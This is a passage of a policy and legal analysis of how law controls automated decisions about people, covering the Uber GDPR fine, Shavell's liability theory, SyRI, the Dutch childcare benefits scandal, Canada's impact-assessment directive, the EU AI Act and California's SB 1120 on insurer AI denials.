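Some of the incidents happened after the investigation began, so opening it did not immediately protect anyone. An early order to stop automatic deactivations would have helped drivers in 2021 far more than a fine in 2026. The GDPR lets an authority restrict or ban the use of personal data without waiting to impose a fine, as the Italian authority did with ChatGPT.

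The fine doesn't compensate the drivers either, because the money goes to the state. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A driver who lost an account in 2018 would have to show, at least eight years later, what they would otherwise have earned.

### Shavell's four conditions

The law can control a risk by making people pay for the harm they cause (liability) or by requiring them to take certain precautions beforehand (regulation). In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) names four conditions that determine which works better.

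Whether liability or regulation works better depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If a factory understands its machines better than any official does, liability lets it choose sensible precautions, whereas an official might require useless ones. If the official knows more, regulation is better.

Another consideration is whether the injurer could pay for all the harm. A firm with €1 million in assets loses no more by causing €50 million of harm than by causing €1 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses such firms in a separate model of accidents.

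Liability is also weak when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because each has lost only a little or cannot tell who caused the loss. But it usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts have to act only when somebody has suffered harm, while a regulator must supervise careful firms as well as careless ones.

Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither method is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and injurers sometimes escape a lawsuit or cannot pay, so each method makes up for some of the other's failures.

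The theory concerns harm, so it does not easily address whether a system was permitted to decide. If software cancels a benefit without permission, but an official would have cancelled it anyway, the claimant may have suffered no loss that a court can value. A purely harm-based system would ignore that breach even if every claimant could afford a lawyer. The Uber fine avoids this problem. The authority imposed it after the event, but for breaking a rule set in advance, so it did not have to calculate what the drivers had lost.

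### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > g

where p is the probability that a regulator discovers and proves the breach, F is the penalty, and g is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a lender with annual turnover of €1 billion dismisses its reviewers, although it has no exemption allowing software to decide alone. It saves €2 million a year, or €8 million over four years. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of turnover, or €40 million. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.05 × €40 million = €2 million, leaving the lender with an expected gain of €6 million. Even the maximum fine deters the lender only if the chance of being caught exceeds 8/40, or 20 per cent.

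Delay weakens the penalty further. If the lender can earn 5 per cent a year on its money and pays a €40 million fine six years after the gain, the fine costs it the equivalent of €40 million / 1.05⁶, or about €29.8 million, when it made the gain. The chance of being caught must then exceed 27 per cent for the fine to deter the lender.

In this formula, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine. Since the law caps fines, a regulator that already imposes large ones has more to gain from finding undisclosed systems than from raising fines further.

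Private claims create a similarly weak incentive when few of the people harmed sue. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, costing each of them €500. The lender would owe €500,000 if all of them sued, but only €35,000 if 7 per cent did, roughly the share of Michigan's cases in which claimants appealed. It would then have little financial reason to spend more than €35,000 on preventing the mistakes.

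Under the formula, Uber's behaviour looks irrational, at least for low ratings. If a proper review cost €100, reviewing 126 drivers would have cost €12,600 a year, while even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the eventual fine had an expected cost of about €825,000. Automating the fraud suspensions may have saved much more. A plausible explanation is that nobody at Uber in 2018 expected a fine near this size. The GDPR had just come into effect, and the Court of Justice did not confirm that Article 22 was a prohibition until December 2023, after the conduct had ended.

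Deterrence depends on the penalty a company expects when it designs the system. If the Uber fine survives the appeal, it may therefore deter other platforms more than the earlier threat of a fine deterred Uber. Sterling notes that European fines on large technology companies often shrink or disappear after years in court.

### A lender and a welfare agency

Shavell's conditions give different answers for a lender and a welfare agency.

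| Condition | Lender | Welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Who knows more about the risk** | The lender knows its model, but not which refused applicants would have repaid | The agency knows its rules and cases, and may know that the rules conflict with the statute |
| **Whether it can pay** | A large bank can, but a start-up may not | The state can, but taxpayers bear the cost |
| **Whether anyone will sue** | Rarely, since the loss is often small and the software invisible | Rarely, since claimants have little money and may miss the deadline |
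| **Administrative cost** | Authorising every model in advance would burden many harmless ones | One examination of one system can cover hundreds of thousands of people |

The case for holding the lender liable rests mostly on the regulator's limited knowledge and on administrative cost. A regulator would struggle to write detailed rules for every scoring model, and approving each new version could take longer than the version stays in use. But refused applicants are so unlikely to sue that liability on its own would do little. Fines partly make up for this if the regulator inspects lenders without waiting for complaints. A narrow advance rule, such as requiring lenders to record who or what made each refusal, would cost little and require no special knowledge of the model.

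The case for control in advance is much stronger for the welfare agency. Its ability to pay creates almost no incentive, because the officials who choose a system don't pay for its mistakes with their own money. If a minister has promised savings, the programme may look successful for years before a court orders repayment, and by then the minister has often left office. A fine on the agency mostly moves public money from one account to another, and the GDPR lets each member state decide whether authorities may fine public bodies.

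Better knowledge doesn't guarantee caution either, since Robodebt went ahead despite warnings from government lawyers. Officials care about their reputations and questions in parliament as well as money, so the threat of exposure may restrain them more than the formula implies, although exposure, like a lawsuit, depends on somebody noticing the harm.

### The court that stopped SyRI

A court can also order a government to stop using a system, which protects people who never knew it had examined them. A Dutch court did this in 2020 with Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes.

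Two or more public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. A foundation then combined their records, replaced names with codes and checked the result against a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud and selected anyone who scored above a cut-off. Analysts at a government inspectorate examined these cases with the real names restored and decided which deserved a "risk report". The report did not itself cut anyone's benefit, but the participating agencies could use it for up to 20 months, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

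Unlike the New South Wales revenue agency, the Dutch government had an express statute for its system, SyRI, in force from January 2014. A group of civil society organisations sued in March 2018, arguing that the law itself was invalid.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court agreed with much of the government's case, including that benefit fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology against it. But Article 8 of the Convention requires a law that interferes with private life to strike a fair balance, and the SyRI law failed this test because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

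The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, saying that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that did not learn from data, but the court said it could not check this. The court also could not tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, a real danger because the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The law allowed 17 categories of data, from tax and housing records to debts, and no independent body examined a whole project before it began. Each agency assessed only its own contribution, and the minister's advisory committee represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

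The Dutch authority had to find out what Uber's software had done, but the Hague court could rule against SyRI without knowing how it worked because it treated the secrecy as a defect in the law. This approach is useful to people who cannot inspect a system, but it depends on a right that requires the state to justify itself. A borrower who is refused a loan has no equivalent claim against a private lender under the Convention.

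Human review counted for less than it would have in the Uber case. The analysts checked for false results before issuing a risk report, but the court found this insufficient because outsiders could not see how they made the final selection. The court did not decide whether SyRI broke Article 22 of the GDPR, but it held that a risk report had a similarly significant effect on a person's private life, even though a penalty did not always follow. Claimants in other countries could use that reasoning if a model selects them for checks.

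The case also avoided Shavell's problem of victims who don't sue. The court ruled the two individuals' claims inadmissible, but Dutch law let interest groups bring the case on behalf of the public. No one had to prove that SyRI had flagged them, which would have been difficult because the reports were secret. The court gave judgment in February 2020, 22 months after the summons. This was quicker than the Uber case, but the SyRI law had already been in force for six years.

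The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. But the court had struck down only the provisions specific to that system and left in place section 64 of the same Act, which allows agencies to share data to combat fraud, so they could still combine records in other ways. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data processing by partnerships of public bodies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". When Amsterdam tested Smart Check in 2023, it was far more open about its model than the state had been about SyRI. A judgment against one system can leave room both for better successors and for similar systems on a new legal basis.

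### What compensation repaired in the childcare benefits scandal

The SyRI judgment awarded no compensation, but in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the state admitted that it had wronged tens of thousands of parents and set out to compensate them. For years, mostly in the 2010s, the tax administration had treated parents as fraudsters over small errors or missing paperwork and demanded back their entire childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. A risk model helped choose which applications to check, and one of its factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

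A ban on solely automated decisions would probably not have prevented this. The model flagged people, but officials made the demands, based on a harsh reading of the law that the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. Many parents went to court and lost.

The compensation scheme pays every recognised victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed every application, more than 69,000 in all, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Government answers published by the parliament's upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), show that about 60 per cent of recognised parents received the minimum, the average was about €40,400, and the total had passed €1.7 billion. These figures imply about 42,000 recognised parents, and an average of roughly €56,000 for those who received more than the minimum.

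The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 over the use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Together the fines come to less than 0.4 per cent of the €1.7 billion compensation, and the state paid both. If the prospect of paying that compensation did not make officials cautious, a slightly larger fine probably would not have either.

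A drawback of the flat payment is that it gives the same €30,000 to a parent who briefly owed a few thousand euros and to one whose life the debt wrecked, unless the second parent can prove a larger loss. When members of the upper house asked how often compensation had exceeded the actual damage, the government replied with the sums it had paid. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, acknowledges questions about press reports of possible overcompensation.

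I think the flat payment is still defensible on these facts.

The payment reached parents years sooner than an exactly calculated amount would have. An exact calculation would have required looking closely at each family's circumstances, which the tax administration had failed to do originally. Some parents are still waiting for a decision on additional damage.

Repayment can clear a debt, and a further sum can cover interest, legal costs and some lost income. Money does much less for parents who lost a home or a marriage while the debt stood, or whose children the authorities took into care. The July letter describes the compensation operation as moving towards completion, more than five years after the government resigned.

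## Approval and assessment before a system is used

The main reason to examine a system before anyone uses it is that compensation comes too late for a parent who has already lost a home. Prior approval also shifts the burden of proof to the organisation, which has to show that it may use the system. A regulator that acts afterwards has to find the system and prove a breach.

The organisation itself can examine the system, an outside body can certify it against a standard, or the law can forbid its use until a regulator grants a licence.

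When a welfare agency assesses its own system, the assessment records only what its officials were willing to sign on a certain date, so it is weak evidence that the agency had the legal power to automate. It still has some use, because an agency that named one statute in it before launch can't easily rely on a different one after a complaint.

A certificate from an outside testing firm is better evidence, but mostly about the product. The firm can establish that an eligibility model is as accurate as its maker claims. It usually tests the model before anyone has bought it, so it can't know which statute a buyer will rely on or whether the buyer's staff will read the files. A valid certificate therefore doesn't show that the buyer has the authority to let the model decide.

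A regulator's licence comes closest to settling whether a system may decide. For a private lender, it could settle almost every question except whether Article 22 of the GDPR allows software to decide alone. A public body would still need legal authority of its own, which a licence for its software does not normally provide.

### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess an automated system before they launch it. The Secretariat is the department that serves the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government spending and administration. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020.

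Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that follows fixed rules as well as machine learning. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers a system that only supports an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by adding a human reviewer, the way a company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

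The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, then publishes the second result. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover mitigation, such as audit trails, privacy protection and ways to appeal. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. With R as the risk score, the final percentage is

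R / 169, or 0.85 × R / 169 with the deduction.

That percentage sets the level, which determines what the department must do. The last three rows of this table follow the directive's 2023 text.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| **Expected impact** | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| **Expert review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
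| **Final decision** | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| **Approval to operate** | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant. The department chooses the expert, who can be a federal employee or a paid contractor, so the review is only partly independent. The department must publish the review or a summary before launch. At the higher levels, it must also give anyone refused a benefit an explanation of the decision in their case.

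### Scoring a cancelled benefit

Suppose a Canadian department wanted a system like the Australian one that cancelled job seekers' payments. The guide to the questionnaire gives the maximum score for each area but not the value of each answer, so scores for this system can only be a plausible guess.

| Area | Maximum | Assumed score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project** | 22 | 14 | It serves people with little money |
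| **System** | 17 | 11 | It makes the decision and carries it out |
| **Algorithm** | 15 | 6 | Its fixed rules are easy to explain |
| **Decision** | 8 | 2 | It makes one type of decision |
| **Impact** | 52 | 36 | People lose the income they live on |
| **Data** | 55 | 27 | It uses personal records from several sources |
| **Total** | 169 | 96 | |

A score of 96 is 57 per cent, which is Level III. An official would have to make each final decision, and the deputy head would have to approve the system.

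Suppose the department also keeps good audit trails, consults claimants' groups and offers a clear route of appeal, and so earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points. That is just over 80 per cent, so its risk score is cut by 15 per cent, from 96 to 81.6, which is 48 per cent of the maximum. The system drops to Level II, where software may make the final decision and the deputy head need not approve the system. With 61 mitigation points it would have stayed at Level III. The same deduction would move any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

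The deduction is defensible as an incentive for departments to build safeguards, and an easy appeal does reduce the harm from a wrong refusal. But a discretionary power requires the decision-maker to weigh a job seeker's circumstances whatever the impact level, and an audit trail doesn't meet that requirement. A department that took Level II as permission to automate this step would repeat the Australian fault, even if its paperwork were complete.

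The Secretariat also instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which could lower the level for no good reason. If a less careful team didn't know the answers that accounted for 12 of the 96 points, it would score 84, or just under 50 per cent, and reach Level II without any mitigation. Assigning the highest score to unknown answers would give teams a reason to find the answers.

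The questionnaire covers whether a project needs new legal authority, but only as one topic in an area worth at most 22 points. A missing legal power ought to stop a project, however low its score. The directive deals with this better elsewhere, by requiring departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests using that advice to confirm that the programme has the authority it needs. But officials can ignore their lawyers' advice, as Australian officials did over Robodebt.

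### Whether departments comply

There is little public evidence on how many departments follow the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests the Secretariat had no reliable figure. The review proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish a yearly overview.

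Some departments clearly use the questionnaire. *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police among them. One assessment published by the Government of Canada concerns a machine-learning model that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload. The department's statement there that it deployed the model in strict compliance with the Secretariat's guidelines may well be true, but it is a self-assessment.

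Canada's new public register of government AI covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, including some that departments are still studying or developing. Many of the systems may need no assessment because they make no decisions about people, so the register alone doesn't show how many should have been assessed. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the register partly from published assessments, but also from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, so the assessments alone evidently didn't give them a full list.

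The current version of the directive dates from 24 June 2025. The amendments aimed to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The 2026 guide to the questionnaire mentions a duty to approve assessments and two reporting duties, compared with one in the 2023 text. The government has therefore probably adopted at least part of the 2024 proposal. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to The Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a newsletter for people who build digital services.

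A claimant can't enforce any of this directly. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, explains that an administrative directive of this kind binds officials internally. It lacks the force of law and gives outsiders no rights, and officials who break it face administrative rather than judicial sanctions. A court can still review the refusal itself, for instance if an official applied a policy too rigidly. But a claimant whose only complaint is that the department skipped the questionnaire would probably lose.

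### Benefits and credit under the EU AI Act

Unlike Canada's directive, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is law and covers companies as well as public bodies. It places most duties on the provider (the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name) and fewer on the deployer.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One is evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. Another is assessing a person's creditworthiness, though this excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

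The list applies only to AI, and the Act's preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside the Act, and the Australian aged-care algorithm, which the responsible department describes as a set of rules, probably would too. Canada's directive would cover both. Its approach seems better for this purpose, because losing a payment does the same harm whether the software is simple or complex.

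A provider can also claim an exemption from the high-risk classification for a system that doesn't materially influence a decision. For example, a system may qualify if it only performs a preparatory task, such as sorting a loan applicant's documents before an employee reads them. But a system that profiles people can't qualify. Credit scoring is profiling, so it remains high-risk even if an employee carefully reviews the score.

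A model that predicts which benefit claims contain errors also profiles people. Its provider might still argue that Annex III doesn't cover the model, because choosing claims to check is not evaluating eligibility. The Universal Credit model would raise this question if a member state used it.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they must record their reasons and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified the registration form but kept both duties. National authorities can also request the provider's assessment. A regulator can therefore check a claimed exemption, which New York City cannot do when an employer decides, without disclosing it, that the hiring law doesn't apply.

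### What high-risk status requires, and what it doesn't grant

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do these things. Neither duty requires anyone to look at every case. Canada requires a human to make the final decision at Level III, but the AI Act has no such rule for benefits or loans. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force, still governs whether software may decide alone.

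Before first using a high-risk system for these purposes, a public body or a lender must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it might do, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the result to the national authority that enforces the Act but doesn't have to wait for approval. The assessment doesn't have to name the law that allows the deployer to automate the decision, although this would add only one line.

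Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Public bodies must also register their use of these systems, but private lenders don't have to, so a regulator could find a credit-scoring product in the database without learning which banks use it.

For benefits and credit systems, the provider also certifies its own product, without an outside certifier. It checks the system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. According to the amending regulation, the codes that define what outside certifiers may assess currently cover only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III.

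Self-certification is cheaper than a licence, and providers don't have to wait for approval. It also gives the regulator a specific declaration to check later, and a provider that signs a false one has broken the law. Self-certification may often be enough for accuracy and documentation.

According to the Act's preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU or national law, although the label and the CE mark can look like official clearance. A municipality could buy a correctly marked eligibility system, register it and submit its rights assessment, and still have no statute that lets a computer refuse applicants.

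### The postponement to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. Those are real obstacles, since a provider can't easily certify that it meets unfinished standards.

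Some systems will remain exempt for longer, because whether the new rules apply depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the market. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a scoring system to a lender in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other lenders without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The exemption saves companies from rebuilding finished products, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design when a newer one would treat applicants more fairly. The Act as first adopted set a final deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities.

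The amending regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. However, the regulation made bias easier to measure by letting deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and they apply strict safeguards. Without such data, a lender can hardly compare refusal rates by ethnic origin.

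### Two proposals for licensing

Under both the Canadian and the EU rules, the organisation that wants the system usually decides whether to go ahead. Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) to give that decision to a new federal agency. He modelled the agency on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States.

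The agency Tutt proposes would classify algorithms by their complexity and the harm they could do, and set standards for their design and performance. It would keep the most dangerous ones off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective. Models that learn their rules from data are like drugs in that a trial can show they work before anyone understands why.

But a trial measures how well a system performs, so approval from Tutt's agency would not help give a welfare agency the legal power to use it.

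In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that the law treat high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer has justified it. The developer would first assess its own system. If the risk was high, it would have to apply to a regulator, such as a data protection authority, and show that the system was accurate, fair and non-discriminatory, and that its purpose and legal basis were legitimate. The regulator could therefore reject even a very accurate system if there was no legitimate legal basis for using it.

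A licensing requirement resembles the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, but it applies earlier. Under Article 22, a lender judges for itself whether its contracts make automated decisions necessary, and may learn years later that it was wrong. Under a licensing requirement, a platform in Uber's position would have had to justify automatic suspensions before making any.

The proposal places the burden mainly on developers, who may not be able to meet it. A company that sells one eligibility system to 12 municipalities doesn't know what powers each of them has. It would make more sense for the developer to prove that the system is accurate and for each municipality to name its legal power.

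### Capacity, delay and change

A regulator may not have enough staff to examine every system. Suppose 1,000 lenders each use one scoring model and update it every quarter. If the regulator spends 80 hours on each of the 4,000 versions a year, it needs 320,000 hours of work, or about 200 full-time examiners. Fully reviewing each model once a year, and allowing small changes in between, would cut that to about 50 examiners. But someone would have to define a small change, and lenders know their models better than the regulator does. Shavell uses this difference in knowledge as one argument for relying on liability.

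Taxpayers or the companies would have to pay for those examiners. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites a 2022 estimate that applicants' fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry and reports to companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. The institute fears that this gives the industry leverage over its regulator.

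In the United States, a licensing agency would also need its own clearly worded statute. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* judgment in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a law merely because the law is ambiguous. A company that failed to get a licence could argue that the agency had no authority over its software.

Delaying approval can also cause harm. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, and a new system would reduce that to 3 per cent. A six-month delay would mean that 1,000 people were wrongly refused who would otherwise have been paid. If the new system would instead raise the rate to 7 per cent, the same delay would spare 1,000 people a wrongful refusal. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how often new systems are worse than what they replace and how well examiners can identify those that are. Faster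 approval for systems that can grant benefits but not refuse them would avoid much of the harm from delay.

A licence also describes a system as it was on the day of approval, and software often changes afterwards. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Canada requires a department to complete a new questionnaire when it changes a system's functionality or scope.

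Neither trigger would have caught the fault in the Australian cancellations, because the statute had changed while the software stayed the same. Canada's directive partly addresses this by requiring departments to check on a schedule that a system's outcomes comply with their programme's legislation. A better trigger would be any amendment to the statute that the assessment names as the source of the power to decide. If the assessment named one, the body drafting the amendment could then notify the deployer.

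### No obvious point of entry

The FDA is powerful because a company can't lawfully market a new drug without its approval. The AI Now Institute points out that AI has no comparable requirement. A regulator introducing one would have to decide which companies to cover, since counting every company that builds a system for its own use would include retailers such as Walmart. Other organisations adjust the systems they buy, so the version used to refuse people may differ from the one that was sold. A new agency would also have to divide the work with agencies that already regulate particular uses of AI.

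Licensing only the largest models would not help either. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, singled out systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that would miss Robodebt, whose income averaging could run on an ordinary spreadsheet.

Instead of requiring approval before software is sold, the law could require a licence to use it, starting when the software first makes an adverse decision about a real person. This is better suited to determining whether a system may decide, because it applies to the organisation using the software to make decisions and covers software built in-house. However, nobody outside the organisation sees when that first decision is made. A financial supervisor could address this for lenders by adding the requirement to the licences they already hold and making them report any system that can refuse an applicant if they want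 to stay in business, but most employers and online platforms have no such licence.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry that would list each AI system and tie it to an identified person or organisation. Other organisations would deal only with registered systems. This might work for software agents that have to trade with one another, since an unregistered agent would find few partners. It would do less to control a welfare agency's internal program, which can stop a payment without anyone else's cooperation. The proposal has not yet been tested empirically, and the paper includes this among its open questions.

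### Buying software as a gate

Governments already control which systems they buy. A supplier can't install a system in a welfare agency without a contract, and the agency can refuse to sign until it gets the access and records it needs. This requires neither a new regulator nor a definition of the AI market.

The United States already makes security certification a condition of some government purchases. Cloud services must pass a process called FedRAMP before federal agencies may use them to hold government data. FedRAMP doesn't cover who may decide a claim, but it shows that suppliers will accept an examination when a large customer requires one.

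Canada's directive sets conditions more relevant to decisions about people. When a department uses proprietary software, it must obtain and keep every released version. The government also retains the right to access and test the system, or have outsiders do so, for an audit, investigation or court case. An investigator can therefore run the version used to refuse a particular claimant, even if the supplier has since replaced it. Employers in New York that rent hiring tools often can't give their auditors the same access.

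The condition that every version be kept suits ordinary software better than a language model on a supplier's servers, because the supplier is unlikely to hand the model over. A department could instead accept notice before each model change and a log of which version produced each output. It would then know that the model had changed, but it could not rerun the old one.

Contracts and budgets could also require a check of the agency's legal power. A finance ministry could withhold money for a system until the agency's lawyers had named the statute that allows the decision and, separately, any clause that allows a computer to make it, such as those in Australian law. This would give the lawyers some influence over whether the project went ahead. But the finance ministry usually wants the savings as much as the agency does, so publishing the lawyers' answer before anyone signs the contract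 would help.

Purchasing rules don't apply to private lenders, or to systems that an agency's own staff have built. They can also miss new uses of software that an agency already has. If employees start drafting refusals with a general-purpose AI assistant that the agency already pays for, there is no new contract to trigger a check.

An agency can most easily demand logs and access while several suppliers are competing for the contract. Ten years later, when millions of payments depend on one company's system, the agency can't credibly threaten to leave, and the supplier can charge for every log it agrees to add.

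## Limits on authority built into procedures and software

An agency can pass every check before launch and still send out an unauthorised refusal afterwards. Structural control can also apply when a decision takes effect, such as when a letter goes out, a payment stops or an insurer declines to cover an operation. A limit at that point works even if nobody has predicted what the software will recommend, because the recommendation has no effect by itself.

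### Software that may approve but not refuse

One such limit lets software approve requests but allows only a person to refuse them. This makes sense because an insurer will probably fix software that loses it money by wrongly approving treatments, but the patient bears the loss from a wrongful refusal, which may even save the insurer money.

California has a rule of this kind for health insurance. American insurers often require doctors to request approval before a treatment, and they refuse care they consider medically unnecessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers, 84 per cent of which used AI or machine learning for tasks that included these reviews.

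Under California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, a software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An older provision barred any "individual" without such a licence from refusing care, but an insurer could have argued that software is not an individual.

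Without the word "modify", software could grant two of the ten physiotherapy sessions a doctor had asked for, and the insurer could call that an approval. Software could also leave a request unanswered until the patient gave up if the word "delay" were missing.

SB 1120 is less clear about whether software may approve care. Its list of things software may not do omits approvals, which implies that software may make them. But the next sentence requires a clinician to make every "determination of medical necessity", and an approval is arguably such a determination. That sentence refers back to the older provision, which restricts only refusals and modifications, so the law probably does allow software to approve care.

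Canada's directive is stricter at its two highest impact levels, where a person must decide on approvals as well as refusals. The Australian override bill would let a person change a high-risk system's result, but this helps only if somebody notices the result is wrong.

Other American states have followed California. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four that passed such laws in 2025, including Arizona, where a health care provider must independently review a request before the insurer refuses it. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* reports seven more in 2026, most taking effect in January 2027.

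### How California enforces the rule

SB 1120 requires insurers to describe their use of these tools in written policies and keep the tools open to inspection. When an insurer refuses a doctor's request, it must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. The doctor can then call and ask about the patient, and a clinician who never opened the file would struggle to answer. The regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime.

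The Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) supervises health plans in California. It surveys each plan every three years and reviews a statistical sample of case files, according to a July presentation by DMHC (2026). SB 1120 makes compliance with its requirements part of these surveys. A plan last surveyed in December 2024, just before the law took effect, might not face another survey until December 2027.

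DMHC does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 1120. Its recent cases concern more basic duties. It fined Blue Shield of California for 121 late or inadequate answers to its questions about members' complaints. Anthem accepted a corrective plan for its handling of patients' grievances, with an outside auditor and a term that runs until at least 2029, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A regulator that struggles to get answers about complaints will also find it hard to establish who refused a treatment.

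Two lawyers interviewed for AIS Health's *California’s ‘Super Significant’ Law Restricts Payers’ Use of AI* (2025) expected the law's impact to depend on state guidance. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), which followed in May, repeats the statute's prohibitions and explains federal discrimination rules but sets no standard for how closely a clinician must read a file.

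In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz says most of the state laws have the same gap because they require a person to sign off without specifying what that means. He says their effect is unclear.

The laws also miss many patients. Most American workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself. KFF explains that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, exempts those plans from most state insurance law and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, writes that ERISA offers patients notoriously limited remedies.

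ERISA, a federal law, does require these plans to give claims a "full and fair" review. The US Department of Labor used it against a claims administrator that had allegedly refused claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each case. The administrator settled and set up a compensation fund. A general duty to consider each case can therefore cover some automatic refusals, even if the law doesn't mention AI.

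The effect of SB 1120 is hard to measure, partly because insurers say they already comply. KFF Health News reports that Cigna's chief executive told Congress AI is "never used for a denial". If that is true across the industry, insurers could comply fully with the rule without any change in the figures. A useful study would compare how often appeals succeeded before and after January 2025, in California and in a state with no such rule.

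### What the wait costs

When only people may refuse requests, those that the software doesn't approve must wait for review. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a week and its software approves 8,500 immediately. Clinicians must review the other 1,500, which at 15 minutes each takes 375 hours, or a full week's work for about 11 people.

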